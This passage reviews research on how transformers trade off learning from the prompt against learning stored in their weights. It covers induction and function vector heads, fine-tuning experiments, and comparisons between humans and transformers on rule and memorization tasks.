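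The gap shrank during training, and it shrank faster for the 1,500 most common nouns and adjectives than for the 1,500 rarest. When the noun and adjective in a sentence were swapped, as in "The happy is dog", the models increasingly classified each word by its identity instead of its position. Both results fit the theory that a model memorizes common items first. Neither shows that the models lost an ability, because the gap also shrinks when the embeddings improve, and "happy" is arguably still an adjective in a garbled sentence.

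Structural in-context learning (ICL), which works even when a word's embedding is random, appeared early in the MultiBERTs' training and then fell to chance. Anand and colleagues found a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B, a next-word prediction model from EleutherAI. Its accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token peaked and then fell below chance, while its accuracy with ordinary letters, which reflects another kind of ICL, rose to nearly 100%.

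Ordinary few-shot learning did not fade in the Pythia models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested eight checkpoints from each of seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Accuracy began to rise at about step 1,000 of 143,000, when induction heads appeared, and kept rising gradually until training ended.

Other measurements also show in-context learning improving early in training. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that Pythia models improved abruptly between steps 512 and 1,000, and that they improved earlier and faster on familiar kinds of input than on unfamiliar ones. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that the benefit of a longer context grew fastest between 1 billion and 2 billion tokens, which is the same period because one Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens.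 The second paper's curves stop at 10 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of Pythia's training, so they can't show whether the benefit declined later.

### Induction heads that change their function

Yin and Steinhardt also studied which attention heads few-shot learning depends on in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they took each head's average output on normal prompts and inserted it into prompts with shuffled answers. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

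They then replaced each selected head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples each. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy sharply, especially in larger models. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads that were not also strong function vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the general gain from more context. This difference in measures explains much of the disagreement about how important induction heads are.

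Function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Many of them had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction heads help models develop a more effective mechanism, though these heads may have performed both functions at once.

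When a single head stops copying from the context, this looks like transience, but another way of using the context replaces copying. It also draws on stored knowledge, because a model that has worked out that the task is translation still needs to know the foreign word. Few-shot accuracy can therefore rise because the model knows more words, even if it relies on the context less than before.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on prompts where copying a nearby example gives one answer and following the rule in the prompt gives another. About a third favored the copied answer, a few favored neither, and the rest favored the rule's answer. In checkpoints saved during training, models began to favor the relevant parts of the prompt over conflicting examples long before their accuracy rose above chance.

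### Teaching a language model eight addresses

Bryan Chan and colleagues tested the trade-off more directly by making a language model memorize something and then contradicting it in the prompt. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where a person lives, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. The model learned all four real pairs and two of the invented ones.

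The researchers then stated a different city in the prompt, as in "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg. Where does Kaitlyn live?" Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Kjheergg" for all eight people. Afterward, it did so for only four. For two others it gave the memorized city, and for the remaining two it gave a string that was neither, such as "Kjee". For Kaitlyn, the probability of the memorized answer, Kingston, rose from almost zero to 89%. The memorized answer became more likely for all eight people, though it remained extremely unlikely for some.

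This shows that memorizing facts can make a language model ignore its context, but the experiment is very small. The result also depends on the city in the prompt, since the fine-tuned model nearly always followed the context when the city was Toronto instead of an invented name. The two garbled answers suggest that fine-tuning also damaged the model's ability to copy an unfamiliar string, which is a different problem from preferring a stored answer.

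### Why might few-shot learning last in language models?

One proposed reason, which follows from the theory of Bryan Chan and colleagues, is that text contains many rare words. This reason is weak if "words" means single tokens. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and was trained on about 300 billion. If token frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1, even the rarest token would appear about 500,000 times. That might well be enough for ICL to fade, since Singh and colleagues saw it fade on Omniglot within about a million queries per class.

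Names, phrases and facts stay rare for much longer, so the argument applies better to them. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) presents a theory in which data with more rare items help a model choose the right task from the context, especially when the test differs from training, but hurt generalization when training data are limited.

A second reason is that language models are trained with little repetition. The EleutherAI Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt used went through their training data about one and a half times. In the longest Omniglot runs, each of 32,000 drawings was the query about 50,000 times. The Gemini Nano experiment fits this explanation, because it repeated a few facts and the model began to prefer them. But facts also recur across different documents, so a single pass through the data doesn't prevent memorization. This recurrence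 would make the shift to stored answers uneven, with common facts affected first.

Weight decay, the third reason, has the least support. Developers routinely use it to train language models, so it may contribute, but the evidence that it protects ICL comes from small networks, where its effects were mixed.

A fourth explanation seems stronger than the other three. Unlike an Omniglot label, the name of a character in a new story can come only from the context, so training continues to reward using context however much a language model memorizes. This explains why ICL persists in general, but a model could still prefer stored knowledge about a familiar subject when the prompt contradicts it.

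### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

A model can get a fact from its prompt or its weights, but it doesn't use the fact equally well in both cases. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in the prompt or through 200 to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The documents described invented people and things, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

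In one dataset, each document names a fictional celebrity and then describes them, for example as the director of a certain film. The test gives the description and asks which of four names it matches. With the documents in the prompt, the model was almost always right. When it was instead fine-tuned on the documents, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose a name that had followed a description in training and the correct name had never followed one.

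The advantage of the prompt was smaller in other datasets:

- On 100 comparisons between invented creatures, the model was still better at reversing a statement from the prompt, but by less.
- On 69 syllogisms, fine-tuning gave scores above chance, and the prompt gave much better ones.
- On 2,200 documents about 110 connected categories, fine-tuning alone allowed some reversals, probably because other facts in the documents supported the same conclusion. Neither method did well on categories that the documents mentioned in only one fact.

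Lampinen and colleagues then had a model write out inferences from the documents in context, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This often made fine-tuning as good as using the prompt, and sometimes better. They tested only one model family, and their preliminary tests suggest that nonsense words make ICL worse. Fine-tuning is also much shorter than pretraining, which shows a model many versions of the same fact. Still, the results suggest that when a model switches from using the context to using its weights, it may lose the ability to reverse or combine facts.

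In many few-shot prompts, the model uses the context only to identify the question and has to recall the answer from its weights. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model has to infer that the examples are about countries and then recall Greece. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, call this contextual recall. They studied it by training a two-layer transformer on synthetic data with 256 subjects and eight types of attribute. In pretraining, each sequence described a single subject, and filler tokens before each attribute indicated its type.

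After pretraining, the model recalled the facts well in this format but scored close to zero when it had to infer the type from example pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned it on example pairs for half of the subjects. It learned to answer for the other half too, so fine-tuning had taught it a new way to retrieve facts it already knew. This also worked when the fine-tuning sequences included one to five filler tokens and the test sequences had none. Language models may not need this fine-tuning, since ordinary text contains lists and tables that pair many subjects with the same attribute.

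### People and transformers on the same task

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and many small transformers on versions of the same task. A person sees seven images and seven numbers in a ring, with a query image in the center, and must press the right digit. During training, the query image also appears in the ring, and the right number is always three steps clockwise from it. People aren't told this rule, but they get feedback after every trial. They can either discover the rule or memorize the number that goes with each image.

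The researchers varied how often images recurred, using Zipf exponents from 0 to 4, with 30 people in each group. They then tested people without feedback on new images that required the rule and on familiar images whose number was not in the ring. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Training images | Accuracy on new images (rule) | Accuracy on familiar images (memory) |
|---|---|---|
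| Equally common (exponent 0) | 86% | 7% |
| Very skewed (exponent 4) | 17% | 97% |
| Half equally common, half skewed (exponent 2) | 66% | 57% |

Transformers with two attention layers followed the same pattern, and both groups switched strategies at an exponent of about 1. In experiments by Stephanie Chan's team, an exponent of 1 had produced models that were good at both in-context and in-weights learning, but it did not do so here. Across all exponents, 7% of the transformers beat chance on both tests, and these only guessed among the labels in the context. Five of 127 people did well on both tests. With the mixed distribution in the last row, 62% of transformers and 34% of people learned both strategies.

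The order of the mixed data made the clearest difference. One group of 50 people saw the varied images before the repetitive ones, and another group of 50 saw the repetitive ones first. People who saw the varied images first were better at applying the rule to new images, but the two groups remembered familiar images equally well. A combined score for learning both strategies differed only weakly between the groups.

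Transformers learned the strategy that suited the first half of training and gradually lost it in the second half, so they did not end up with both strategies in either order. Their loss of the rule resembles the loss of ICL on Omniglot, because the rule still gave the right answer on the repetitive images. People who had found the rule could apparently memorize images without losing it, but people who had memorized images first had trouble finding the rule later. Similarly, Singh and colleagues' small network never developed ICL once its stored associations were complete.

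People and transformers also search the context differently. In another experiment, the researchers blurred the screen and had 40 people move a small clear window over it with a mouse. People trained on varied images usually found the image that matched the query and then moved to its number. The transformer uses an induction head to perform the same two steps, but it links every image in the context to its number in parallel, while people link only the one they need.

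The comparison is limited because the transformers started from random weights, while the people had a lifetime of practice at finding rules. The experiments were also too short to show whether people would stop using a rule after millions of trials.

### Learning in blocks or in a mixed order

*Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) uses in-context and in-weights learning to explain older findings about people. When a simple rule defines two categories, people learn better if they see all the examples of one category before the other. When no simple rule exists, they learn better if the examples are randomly mixed. Psychologists have often explained this with two separate learning systems.

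Russin and colleagues reproduced both effects in one transformer. They compared it with published human results and ran no new experiments on people. Each item had two features with eight possible values each, and the network saw 32 of the 64 items. A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixed examples in every condition, because learning the second category in a block erased the first. They then trained another network on many rule-based tasks so that it developed ICL. This network did better with blocked examples on a new rule-based task. When they rotated the categories so that no single feature defined them, ICL failed and the network had to rely on weight changes, which worked better with mixed examples.

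The account depends on in-context and in-weights learning sharing a loss, as in Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model. When in-context learning fails, the larger errors lead to more in-weights learning.

In a second task, the network placed colored animals on a five-by-five grid, with color setting one coordinate and animal the other. In the original human study, 47 of 58 people worked out the positions of unseen combinations after learning in blocks, compared with 36 of 60 after learning in a mixed order. The network also did better with blocks, but only because its practice tasks had used blocks. Two language models without such practice, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, also did better with blocks when given the examples in their prompts. They did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid, a version nobody had tested on people.

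The researchers also blocked the network's attention to some of the examples in its context. The network then learned more slowly and made more errors, but afterward it remembered more of the answers without the context. Human studies have found a similar trade-off. People who have to keep more items in mind learn more slowly but remember better later, and recordings of their brain activity show stronger error signals while they learn. The memory tests differ in that the human studies tested people after a delay, while the network's test only removed the examples from its input.
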